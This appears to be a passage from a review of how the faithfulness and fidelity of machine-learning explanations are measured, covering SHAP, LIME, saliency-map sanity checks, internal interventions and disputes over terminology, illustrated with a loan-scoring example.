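Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree in this way even for a model whose score never falls when a feature is added. They trace the disagreements to three choices, which they write as a single formula:

faithfulness of *e* = 𝒜 over ω ~ ν of ℓ(ω; *s*).

Here *e* is the explanation, and the distribution ν determines which altered inputs ω the analyst compares with the case. The analyst uses the rule ℓ to assess the model's response to each altered input, then uses 𝒜 to combine the assessments into one number. They call this formula the faithfulness functional and rewrite eight published criteria in its terms.

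| Criterion | Altered inputs | Response that favors the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes | The entries predict the size of the change in the score |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features set to reference values | Larger sums of entries go with larger drops |
| Comprehensiveness | Named features removed | A large drop |
| AOPC | Top-ranked features altered in growing sets | A large drop |
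| Prediction gap on important features | Top-ranked features altered at random | A large change in either direction |
| Sufficiency | Only named features kept | A small drop |
| Insertion | Top-ranked features restored in growing sets | A high score |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | All other features altered at random | A small change |

Seven of the criteria average the assessments, while faithfulness correlation computes a correlation. The formula doesn't cover tests that change the model, such as RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). ROAR replaces the highest-ranked features in the training data, trains a new model and measures how much accuracy falls.

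Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the criteria define different quantities. Each rewritten criterion ranks explanations exactly as the original does, so the differences don't come from how accurately anyone computes them. They also point out that an explanation usually doesn't make clear which claim is meant. A notice that names delinquency and inquiries could mean that the score depends on those two problems, which comprehensiveness tests, or that those two are enough to produce a high score, which sufficiency tests. An analyst has to decide which claim matters for their purpose before choosing a criterion.

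The loan example supports them. Every number in the table of breakdowns is exact, so measurement error can't explain why the columns disagree.

### The case that the measurements are unreliable

Tomsett and colleagues raise the more basic question of whether these tests are reliable, meaning that they give consistent results. They examined this with methods borrowed from psychology. A test must be reliable to be valid, though a reliable test may still measure the wrong thing.

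They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, and reached 86% accuracy. They then applied four explanation methods that score each pixel, along with an edge detector that ignores the classifier. They graded the results with AOPC and with a correlation between each pixel's importance and the effect of changing it. To remove a pixel, they replaced it with either the average value or a random color. They ran three checks:

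- **Agreement between images:** whether a measure ranks the explanation methods in the same order for every image. Krippendorff's α is 1 if the order never changes and 0 if it is random.
- **Agreement between methods:** whether images that get high grades with one explanation method also get high grades with the others.
- **Agreement between measures:** whether different measures give similar grades to the same explanations.

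Tomsett and colleagues found that the measures could be unreliable for individual images, were sensitive to implementation details, and did not capture the same notion of fidelity. They warned that rankings of explanation methods based on such measures can be untrustworthy.

Shanklin and colleagues themselves argue that the measures capture different notions, so they can accept that finding. Variation between images may also arise because the best method can depend on the case. For example, the three breakdowns in the table differ for an applicant with all four problems but are identical for an applicant who has only a delinquency and many inquiries. Even so, a developer who chooses a method for its high average grade needs to know whether it will do well on the next case, and a low α means that nobody can predict this.

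Sensitivity to how the analyst replaces a pixel is harder to defend. An average color and a random color create different comparisons, but a reader of the explanation rarely has a reason to care about only one of them. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether such choices are part of the question being asked or of how the answer is measured.

Later studies contain evidence for both views. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* extends the comparison of measures to explanations of tabular classifiers, and *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adopts two of the reliability checks for images. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, reports that infidelity and a criterion called monotonicity ranked explanation methods in ways unrelated to the other faithfulness measures. Infidelity could differ because it measures something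 else. Doubling every entry in a breakdown changes its infidelity but not its ranking, so criteria that use only the ranking would give both versions the same grade. But neither infidelity nor monotonicity showed statistically significant differences between the explanation methods, which suggests that noise is part of the problem.

Analysts can also misread a measure. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, audited SHAP and LIME on models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar. They replaced the *k* highest-ranked features with their averages and calculated

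fidelity = 1 − |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with the top *k* replaced)| / |*f*(*x*)|.

The formula gives 1 when replacing the features changes nothing, but the paper interprets a value near 1 as a sign that the features matter. Replacing LIME's top three features for a neural network changed the prediction by less than 2% on average, and the paper takes the resulting score of 0.984 as evidence that the network relies on them. The same formula is part of an overall "Trust Score", so explanations score higher for naming features that don't matter.

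For a model made of boosted decision trees, the fidelity of SHAP and LIME stayed close to 0.62 whether Ralinirina and colleagues replaced 3 of the 83 features or 82. They attribute this to the model's overconfidence. The top three features may instead account for nearly the whole effect, in which case SHAP and LIME both identified them correctly.

Sarpong and Commey, drawing on Tomsett and colleagues, recommend using several different measures and reporting where they disagree. This is sound advice for a researcher comparing explanation methods in general, but more measures don't necessarily help someone with a specific question. If an applicant wants to know which single entry to correct, a breakdown's poor comprehensiveness for pairs of features is irrelevant.

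### What a high fidelity score can hide

A surrogate can match a model closely and still miss the reason for using that model. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions, with an R² of 0.92. Eshbaugh then compared all the models with the actual costs.

| Model | R² against actual costs |
|---|---|
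| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the actual costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network's predictions | 0.67 |

The network outperforms a linear model because of the small part of its behavior that the surrogate doesn't reproduce, so the surrogate's coefficients don't explain that advantage.

The surrogate does worse than the other linear model (0.67 against 0.78). If both are ordinary least-squares fits to the same cases, they can differ only by a linear fit to the network's errors. The gap would then mean that the surrogate reproduces systematic errors in the network, and a better-trained network would have a better surrogate. But no linear surrogate could recover the nonlinear part of the network's advantage, however well the network was trained.

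Eshbaugh also trained a network to predict California house prices, using only areas in the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's fidelity to the network, measured by R², was about 0.65 both in that range and in the richest tenth of areas. But the surrogate's typical error in predicting prices was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle range and 0.086 lower in the richest areas, so the network lost its advantage with little change in the fidelity score.

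Average fidelity can also be high when fidelity is poor for some groups of people. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used four datasets to measure how often explanation models agreed with the models they imitated. They calculated the gap between overall agreement and agreement for the group where it was lowest, and the average gap between pairs of groups.

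The largest gaps appeared when LIME explained neural networks. In data on law students' bar exam results, agreement for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 percentage points below the overall figure. In data on whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, agreement differed by 20.6 points between men and women. Overall agreement was above 85% in every case. The gaps were much smaller in data on reoffending and deaths in intensive care, and when LIME explained logistic regression, which is closer to LIME's linear formula. Surrogates fitted to the whole dataset had gaps of up to 13.5 points from the average.

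SHAP had no gaps when it used all the features. This is weaker evidence in its favor than it seems, because SHAP's entries always add up to the model's output for the case they explain. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited the number of features, as people often do to keep explanations short, SHAP had gaps too.

Such gaps can mislead someone who uses a surrogate to check whether a model is fair. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that a surrogate misstates the difference between two groups' average outputs by the difference between its average errors for those groups. For example, the Shapley points table is 2 points too high for anyone who has just one of the two interacting problems. If 60% of younger applicants and 20% of older ones have just one, the average errors are 1.2 and 0.4 points. An auditor who used the table would overstate the younger group's disadvantage by 0.8 points.

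Giving more weight to cases that LIME's first fit got wrong narrowed the gaps on three of the datasets but did not remove them. Giving each group equal weight when fitting decision-tree surrogates had mixed results. Making the law-school network itself fairer reduced one surrogate's gap from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the network performed somewhat worse.

### When explanation methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several breakdown methods on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. Most considered methods to disagree if they named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. Nearly all thought the entries were not comparable across methods.

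Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods to a neural network trained on data about 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features for each. The network predicted whether COMPAS, a commercial system for estimating the risk of reoffending, would rate a defendant as high or low risk. For fourteen of the fifteen pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants. Disagreement was sometimes stronger on a credit dataset with twenty features, and stronger still on news articles, where each word is a feature.

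Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models make it harder for each method to find the true explanation, so different methods go wrong in different ways. Their results also fit a simpler account, that the methods measure different things. Plain slopes agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over slightly altered inputs. Integrated gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies each slope by the feature's value. But methods from one pair disagreed with methods from the other, even for logistic regression, which is simple enough to interpret directly. A slope measures how the output responds to a small change, while a slope times a value measures a contribution relative to zero, so two correct methods can rank the same features differently.

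In a second study, Krishna and colleagues chose pairs of conflicting explanations and showed them to 25 data scientists and academic researchers, about half of whom had also taken part in the interviews. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option, but chose the method that multiplies slopes by values only 7.0% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third were that an explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favors the more plausible explanation, which may not be the more accurate one.

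Fourteen participants said they encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favorite method, and five had no way of resolving the conflict. The other two proposed measuring fidelity or something similar, but they would then have to choose among measures that also disagree.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that explanation methods agree more about it. This spares users a confusing choice, but it changes the model being explained, and methods that agree can still all miss the same thing.

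### The steps no score reveals

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight criteria, all of which use only the model's scores. They acknowledge that someone could define faithfulness differently, as requiring the model's internal computation to run through the features or steps that the explanation names. None of the eight criteria tests for this.

A catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, a German AI research center, warns that a surrogate can perform as well as the original model without relying on the same reasoning. It recommends checking the surrogate's "internal fidelity", typically by computing SHAP breakdowns for both models and counting how many top features they share. This check may still miss a difference in mechanism. For the two loan programs, it would find complete overlap, although their steps differ.

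## Experiments that intervene inside the model

A developer can tell the lender's two programs apart by switching off a step in each, even though they normally produce the same scores. Replacing the product in 4·H·U with 0 removes all 4 points from an applicant with both a short history and high utilization. Replacing |H − U| with 0 in 2(H + U) − 2|H − U| leaves that applicant with 4 points but raises the score of someone with only one of the two problems from 0 to 2.

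Anyone with access to a program can check an explanation that names a step in its computation. Researchers have run such checks on neural networks, mostly image classifiers, by scrambling the weights or changing the activity of chosen neurons.

### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested saliency maps, which are breakdowns that give each pixel of an image a number. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the map at each stage. A map that stays the same while the network loses everything it learned cannot be explaining what the network learned. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on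 the correct labels.

Plain slopes passed the test, as did GradCAM, which locates important regions using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM. The maps from both failing methods hardly changed no matter how much of the network was randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. The result for integrated gradients depended on the measure. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the signs of the map's entries no longer matched the original ones.

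Later work made these failures harder to interpret. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so trained and untrained networks may both respond to it, and a correct map would then be similar for both. They designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the picture. In one, each image paired an object such as an espresso with an unrelated one such as a baboon, and only the first object determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed the check on this task, giving clearly different maps for trained and untrained networks.

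Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two more problems with the test. First, maps of pure noise get excellent grades, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. Second, if the early layers ignore a pixel, no change to the later layers can make it matter, so a correct map should keep that pixel's entry near zero throughout the test. They also found that Guided Backpropagation beat plain slopes when they covered parts of the image and watched the output, although it ranked below them under randomization. Researchers still use the test, but *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) reports that GradCAM's grades were very close to zero whatever the network's accuracy, and therefore judges the test unsuited to that method.

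The main weakness of randomization as a test of faithfulness is that random weights change the model's outputs as well as its steps, so a method that uses only outputs can pass. In *LightX3ECG* (2022), a study of heart recordings, SHAP passed because its rankings before and after randomization were only weakly correlated (0.16 and 0.18). In *Playing the network backward* (2026), LIME and KernelSHAP were applied to a fully randomized image network, whose output no longer changed when they switched regions of the image on and off. Both methods produced blank maps, which count as completely different from the originals. Yet either method would still give the lender's two programs the same breakdown. Passing shows that an explanation depends on the model's outputs, but not whether it also depends on the steps that produce them.

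### A high score by another route

A more direct approach is to keep the trained model, find the parts that produced a particular prediction, and switch off only those. A small program shows why this can matter even for an explanation that is right about every output:

score = 4·H·U + 4·H·(1 − U)

The two terms always add up to 4·H, so a breakdown of 4 for short history and 0 for utilization has perfect fidelity. For an applicant with both problems, the first term supplies the 4 points. If a tester keeps the short history and resets utilization, the score is still 4, but the second term supplies it. Switching off the first term drops the applicant's score to 0 but leaves the altered profile's score at 4. The test therefore gave the right answer through a term that contributed nothing to the applicant's original score.

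Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call this pathway rerouting and show that it happens in image classifiers. They worked with the insertion score, which is high if restoring an image's top-ranked pixels first quickly restores the classifier's confidence. Their experiment has three steps:

1. **Optimize a map for the insertion score.** Five nested masks keep between 10% and 90% of the image, and an optimizer adjusts them to make the predicted class score as high as possible. The average of the masks ranks the pixels.
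2. **Find the channels that support the original prediction.** A channel is a group of neurons that look for the same pattern in different parts of the image. Working on the whole, unaltered image, the researchers set to zero whichever channel in the last feature layer lowers the class's probability most, then the next, and stop once the probability has fallen to half its original value.
3. **Repeat the insertion test with those channels off.** The surviving share of the score is ρ = (insertion score with the channels off) / (insertion score with the network intact).

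A high ρ means that the network reaches its prediction on the partly restored images without the channels it relied on for the original image. Zhang and McMillan used two standard networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, and 3,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday pictures.

| Method | Insertion, VGG16 | ρ, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | ρ, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized for insertion | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.822 |
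| FG-VCE (best ordinary insertion score) | 0.487 | 0.418 | 0.566 | 0.457 |
| GradCAM | 0.453 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.433 |
| RISE (averages random masks) | 0.431 | 0.357 | 0.480 | 0.382 |
| Plain slopes | 0.210 | 0.339 | 0.257 | 0.350 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.098 | 0.357 | 0.154 | 0.335 |
| Optimized, strict correction | 0.512 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.422 |
| Optimized, looser correction | 0.566 | 0.423 | 0.626 | 0.458 |

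The optimized maps have by far the best insertion scores, and they retain about 80% of those scores when the supporting channels are removed. On VGG16, multiplying the average score by the average fraction retained gives roughly 0.58, which is higher than any ordinary method scores with the network intact.

When Zhang and McMillan switched off the same number of channels at random in VGG16, ρ was about 0.995 for nearly every method, so the number of missing channels does not explain the drop for the other methods. The optimized maps also had the highest ratio at each of three layers and three stopping points. On photographs of 200 bird species, their ratio was 0.736, compared with 0.540 for the next highest method. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional network, their ratio was 0.865.

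### Predictions from a black image

In a second test, the researchers ran the same optimization from an all-black image toward each of 999 categories, none of which was the category the network already predicted for black. The network's top prediction then matched the requested category in 92.8% to 97.9% of attempts on four older convolutional networks, 99.5% on DeiT-Small (a vision transformer) and 100% on ConvNeXt-Tiny.

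A black image contains no evidence of a goldfish, so the evidence must come from the mask. The mask blends the black with a uniform reference color, and optimizing the mask can produce a pattern that the network recognizes. A ragged mask can similarly add shapes to a real photograph.

The black-image test matters most for the transformer, where the surviving share was less useful. For this model, the researchers switched off image patches instead of channels, and the ratio for the optimized maps (0.453) was slightly lower than the ratios for two ordinary methods (0.467 and 0.462).

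An analyst who checked deletion as well as insertion would also have seen that something was wrong, because the optimized maps had the worst deletion scores in the ImageNet comparison (0.185 on VGG16, against 0.130 for the worst ordinary method). But these output scores could not have shown that the predictions were coming through different channels.

### What the correction costs

During the optimization, Zhang and McMillan's correction, ClipGrad, blocks any part of an adjustment to the mask that would push a neuron's activity further from its value on the original image. The strict version does this whether the activity would move above or below that value. The looser version only stops neurons that were inactive on the original image from switching on.

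The strict version cuts the insertion score from 0.729 to 0.512 on VGG16 and from 0.849 to 0.590 on ResNet50. But it also lowers ρ to the range of ordinary methods, reduces the success rate with black images to 0.1% or less, and improves the deletion scores. The looser version lowers the insertion score less and has a somewhat higher ρ. Both versions still beat every ordinary method on insertion on ImageNet, so most but not all of the unconstrained maps' lead depended on rerouting.

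A single internal test is not enough, as one variant shows. This variant only stops activity from falling below its original value. Its ρ on VGG16 is an unremarkable 0.424, but it produced the requested category from a black image 95.2% of the time.

### How far the result extends to ordinary breakdowns

The researchers removed what the original prediction depended on, and the explanation kept most of its success. This is direct evidence that an explanation can have high fidelity without faithfulness, because the researchers did not have to infer the mismatch from a disagreement between scores.

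This is evidence that it can happen, but not that it usually does. An optimizer built these maps to score well on the insertion test, whereas an analyst computing a SHAP or GradCAM breakdown would not optimize for that test. Ordinary methods had ratios between about 0.34 and 0.46 on ImageNet, and they might do better or worse on other models. The comparison did not include KernelSHAP or LIME.

By design, the original image keeps just under half of its probability when the channels are off, so a ratio near or below 0.5 means that the partial images need those channels about as much as the whole image does. A ratio of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that an explanation is 40% unfaithful. The ordinary ratios also rise with the stopping point. On VGG16's last feature layer, they were 0.21 to 0.28 when the researchers stopped at a quarter of the original probability, and 0.49 to 0.56 when they stopped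 at three quarters. The ratios for the optimized maps stayed between 0.73 and 0.85.

A low ratio does not prove that a method is faithful either. Integrated gradients had one of the lowest ratios, but its maps barely restored the prediction. Zhang and McMillan say that their measures rank methods but do not certify them, and that altered images closer to real photographs might allow less rerouting.

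### SHAP tested by steering internal features

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied SHAP to quantities inside GPT-2 Small, a language model, as it processed movie reviews. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity of one layer as a combination of 32,768 features, most of them inactive at any moment. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a review is positive. One probe was linear and another was a small neural network.

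SHAP divided the probe's output among the internal features. To check the result, the researchers steered the language model: they increased one feature at a time at the last token of a review and measured how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. They did this for 116 features that had a nonzero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5% of reviews. They compared SHAP's entries, averaged over 2,000 reviews, with the measured effects in two ways:

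- **Importance:** do features with larger entries have larger effects, ignoring plus and minus signs?
- **Direction:** do features with positive entries push toward "wonderful" and those with negative entries toward "awful"?

For the linear probe, the rank correlation was 0.256 for importance and −0.054 for direction. For the neural probe, the correlations were 0.279 and −0.157. Neither direction result was distinguishable from zero. SHAP's ranking therefore weakly indicated which features mattered in GPT-2 but gave no usable indication of the direction of their effects.

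These results are weaker evidence about SHAP than they seem, because SHAP explained the probe while the steering measured the language model. SHAP's values are exact for a linear probe, so a low correlation cannot come from errors in describing the probe. It shows that what the probe relies on is a poor guide to what GPT-2 relies on. The same problem arises when someone explains a surrogate model and draws conclusions about the original.

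The direction result for the linear probe was also nearly inevitable. Each averaged entry equals the feature's weight times the difference between its average activity in the 2,000 reviews and in 100 background reviews. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the sign of that difference is mostly chance, and multiplying by it scrambles the signs of the weights. The weights alone had a direction correlation of 0.410.

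Breakdowns of individual reviews avoid this averaging. Xie and Al-Moubayed switched features off in 100 reviews and counted only the features active in each review. The direction score was 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural one, which is better than for the averaged entries but still weak.

They also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a clause with a sentiment word, SHAP ranked a feature whose activity had changed above an unchanged one about 79% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word, it did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance. The attributions for the neural probe from SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler slope-based method agreed with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) much more than any of them agreed with the effects of steering.

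### What these tests require

All of these experiments require the researcher to read the model's intermediate values, overwrite them and run the rest of the computation, which a model-agnostic audit cannot do. ClipGrad also needs slopes at each layer. Access to the weights helps even without an intervention. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) found that, on average, 47% of the inputs that SHAP marked as relevant had only zero-weight connections to the network's hidden layer, so they could not affect the output. Exact Shapley values with a fixed reference or independent draws would be 0 for those inputs, so the error probably arose because the software estimated the values from a limited sample.

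Even with access, the results depend on how the researcher intervenes. Zhang and McMillan set channels to zero partly because replacing them with average values sometimes pushed ρ above 1. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) warns that later layers can compensate for a missing part and make it look less important than it is. Interactions between parts can also be hard to detect. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) examined patching, which replaces a part's activity with its activity on another input. In 171 of 185 runs on language models, a predicted interaction between two parts was more than ten times as visible when the researchers patched both together as when they patched one at a time. The same problem arises with inputs that interact, such as short history and high utilization.

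Madsen, Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, conclude that developers should build the explanation into the model. They require that the variables named in an explanation take part in the computation, that its numbers predict the effect of an intervention, and that the model has been trained to handle the altered inputs. An outside auditor could check the second condition when the intervention changes the inputs, but could not check the first. Their 8-billion-parameter model was trained on text with missing words, so a missing word is a familiar input. Its final step adds up contributions from labeled concepts plus a remainder. The explanation is guaranteed to match that sum, but not the layers that calculate the concepts. The model's average benchmark results are within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16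 times as much computation.

There is little to report for tabular scoring models. *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) ran a weight-randomization test on California house prices, but it tested estimates of an explanation's uncertainty rather than the explanation itself. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* as the first causal analysis of the inside of a tabular foundation model, a network pretrained to make predictions from new tables of data. When the outcome was *a*·*b* + *c*, switching off one attention head (a part that combines information across features) in the first layer had about five times the effect of switching off any other head at any layer. But when they corrupted the inputs and then restored that head's activity, the effect was largest at a different layer. They used two synthetic datasets and did not test whether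 a feature-importance breakdown matched their findings.

No published study appears to have measured the surviving share for a credit model, but a lender could. A boosted-tree model's score is the sum of the outputs of many trees. A developer could remove the trees that contribute most to an applicant's score and check whether a profile that keeps only the top-ranked features still scores high.

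## How researchers name and interpret the gap

Researchers use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" inconsistently, so two papers that seem to disagree may be answering different questions. Researchers also disagree on substance. Some consider a true description of a model's behavior faithful, while others require the description to match the model's internal computation.

### The same words for different things

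Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, define fidelity as how accurately an interpretable model imitates a black box, a model whose workings people cannot see or follow. They measure it like a classifier's accuracy, with the black box's outputs as the right answers. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration use the same word for agreement between an explanation and the model's internal mechanisms in *Evaluating Explainability*, their framework for AI in medical devices. A manufacturer could therefore report 95% fidelity to a model's outputs without having tested whether the explanation matches the model's internal mechanisms.

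Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, prefer the term descriptive accuracy, the degree to which an interpretation captures "the relationships learned by machine learning models". These relationships could be between inputs and outputs or between parts inside the model, and later papers use the term in both senses. *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets* (2020) treats descriptive accuracy as another name for fidelity, measured by how well an explanation reproduces the black box's labels. Jacovi and Goldberg list the term among the names for faithfulness.

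The meaning can also shift within a paper. *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (2020) measures how often a surrogate matches the model's decisions, calls the result fidelity, and then describes the better imitator as "more faithful". *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) defines fidelity similarly but reserves faithfulness for a test that removes highly ranked features. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) defines fidelity as how well an explanation approximates the model's predictions and lists two faithfulness measures under that heading. In all three papers, faithfulness is judged by comparing outputs.

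Definitions are often stricter than the measurements that go with them. Dembinsky and colleagues define fidelity as reflecting the model's true reasoning. They sorted the measures from 362 publications into 41 groups, of which 18 address fidelity directly and 3 partly. They cite 75 publications for tests that alter the features an explanation ranks highly and record the output, 34 for comparing a surrogate's outputs with the model's, and only 3 for comparing a surrogate's internal reasoning with the model's. These figures count proposals, not how often people use each test.

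An older scheme in their review, by Nauta and colleagues, lists correctness and completeness as separate properties of an explanation. Saying that a delinquency adds 3 points to the loan applicant's score is correct but incomplete, because it leaves out the other 6.5 points.

A few researchers use separate names for the two standards. *Composition of Relational Features with an Application to Explaining Black-Box Predictors* (2022) reports predictive fidelity, which is agreement with the model's predictions, and explanatory fidelity, which is agreement with the correct explanation. The researchers could measure explanatory fidelity only on synthetic data, where they knew the correct explanation. On real data, they could report only predictive fidelity, which was about 81%. Zhang and McMillan likewise distinguish output faithfulness from internal faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues use "faithfulness"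 to mean accuracy about a model's behavior on a particular input.

| Source | Term | What the explanation must match |
|---|---|---|
| Guidotti and colleagues | Fidelity | The model's outputs |
| Shanklin and colleagues | Faithfulness | The model's behavior for a particular input |
| Zhang and McMillan | Output faithfulness | The output's response as features are added or removed |
| Zhang and McMillan | Internal faithfulness | The internal pathway behind the original prediction |
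| Murdoch and colleagues | Descriptive accuracy | The relationships the model has learned |
| Jacovi and Goldberg | Faithfulness | The model's true reasoning process |
| Dembinsky and colleagues | Fidelity | The model's true reasoning |
| Lago and colleagues | Fidelity | The model's internal mechanisms |
| Lago and colleagues | Plausibility | An answer that people supply |

### Plausibility against faithfulness

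Plausibility, the last row of the table, is the easiest standard to measure, and people often mistake it for one of the others. Lago and colleagues trained a network to find lesions in synthetic mammograms and compared two kinds of heatmap, Eigen CAM and Ablation CAM. They measured plausibility partly by how much each heatmap overlapped with the lesion's known position, and Ablation CAM did much better.

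This result shows that Ablation CAM's heatmaps were better at marking the lesion, but it doesn't establish that the network relied on the lesion. If a network relied on a label at the edge of the image, an accurate heatmap would mark the label and get a low plausibility score. Dembinsky and colleagues give the same warning about a popular family of tests that compare explanations with answers stored in a dataset. Of the 119 publications they cite for these tests, 69 use answers from human annotators and 50 use synthetic data. They count tests against human answers as evidence of plausibility. Tests on synthetic data can be evidence of fidelity, but only if the data allow just one way to reach the right label, and they note that some synthetic datasets allow several.

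Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgment. They say people can't judge whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning, because anyone who understood the model that well wouldn't need the explanation. They also point out that an explanation has to account for wrong predictions, whereas people asked to mark the relevant evidence usually mark what supports the right answer.

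The first argument is too strong, since a person can know one fact about a model without understanding the rest. A loan officer who knows that the program never receives an applicant's age can reject any explanation that cites age. The officer is using knowledge of the model, unlike an annotator who relies on medical knowledge to mark a lesion.

### If the statements about behavior are true

Suppose the lender's breakdown gives short history an entry of 2. That entry could mean at least three things:

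- Switching short history to the applicant's value adds 2 points on average over all orders. This is true.
- Correcting short history alone would lower the score by 2 points. This is false, because the drop is 4.
- The program adds 2 points for a short history. This is true of the program that adds points and takes some back, and false of the program that multiplies.

Shanklin and colleagues hold that the purpose of an explanation must determine which statement to test. They count the explanation as faithful if that statement is true of the model's behavior. On this view, a gap between a correct breakdown and a faithful one arises only if someone reads the breakdown in the third way.

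This position is practical because anyone who can query the model can check such a statement, and many users, including most loan applicants, need nothing more. It also explains why competent researchers get conflicting results from different tests. Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three possible causes: different ideas of what faithfulness is, different ways of making one shared idea precise, and measurement error. They attribute most of the conflict to the second, because the tests they examined all judge explanations by the model's scores.

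That agreement supports the behavioral position less than it seems to. Their formula covers only tests that use the model's scores, so those tests were bound to share a behavioral standard. The researchers limit their conclusion to such tests.

The position also depends on how people read explanations. Shanklin and colleagues report that Jacovi and Goldberg, in a later paper, called faithfulness "vague and incomplete" as a requirement and proposed holding explanations to the causal story people take from them. Under that standard, if loan officers take the entry of 2 to mean that the program adds 2 points, the lender would have to make that reading true or prevent it. A label such as "average change in score" might help prevent it.

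### If the computation has to match

Zhang and McMillan hold that a faithful explanation must identify features that control the output through the computation that produced the original prediction. They reason that the explanation concerns a prediction already made, while tests on outputs run the model on other inputs, which it may process through different channels. Their experiments showed that this can happen in image classifiers.

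A common argument for this position doesn't quite support it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both, a surrogate that uses race could reproduce the predictions fairly well, but it would explain them by a factor the model did not use. This is a strong objection to judging explanations by agreement on real cases. But a supporter of the behavioral position would reject the surrogate too, because changing only a person's recorded race leaves the model's output unchanged. The two loan programs are a harder test, since they return the same score for every yes-or-no profile.

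Researchers also differ on how closely an explanation must match the computation. Zhang and McMillan require only that the highlighted pixels act through the right channels. A heatmap can meet their standard without describing what the channels compute, and it may mark the background of a picture if the model relied on the background. A stricter standard would require the explanation to describe the steps of the computation, which a list with one number per feature could not do for a program that multiplies two features. Rudin similarly objects that heatmaps show where the evidence is but not how the network uses it. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for one photograph of a dog.

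The stricter version must also specify a level of description. A developer planning a rewrite can choose the level at which the changes will be made, but an auditor with no particular change in mind has no similar basis for choosing.

### Degrees instead of a verdict

Jacovi and Goldberg think that yes-or-no verdicts on faithfulness are unproductive. An explanation loses information because it approximates the model's reasoning, and they infer that it must deviate from that reasoning for some inputs. Critics can therefore find a counterexample to almost any method, which doesn't help anyone decide whether the method is good enough to use. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for measures of how faithful a method is. One kind would grade a method for a particular model and task, since a method might work for movie reviews and fail for question answering.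 Another would identify the inputs for which a method's explanations are reliable.

The Shapley points table shows why the second kind could be useful, at least for outputs. A lender who knew that the table is wrong only for applicants with exactly one of the two interacting problems could rely on it for everyone else.

Degrees of agreement with a model's internal steps are harder to define. For example, if a description of the second loan program includes the points the program adds but omits the points it takes back, there is no obvious percentage to assign to that description. Jacovi and Goldberg leave the exact measures to future work.

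They also conclude too quickly that an explanation that loses information deviates from the computation. An explanation can leave out most of a computation without being wrong about any of it. For example, "It adds 4 points because both problems are present" leaves out how the program combines the two problems, but it is true of both loan programs for every applicant with both.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

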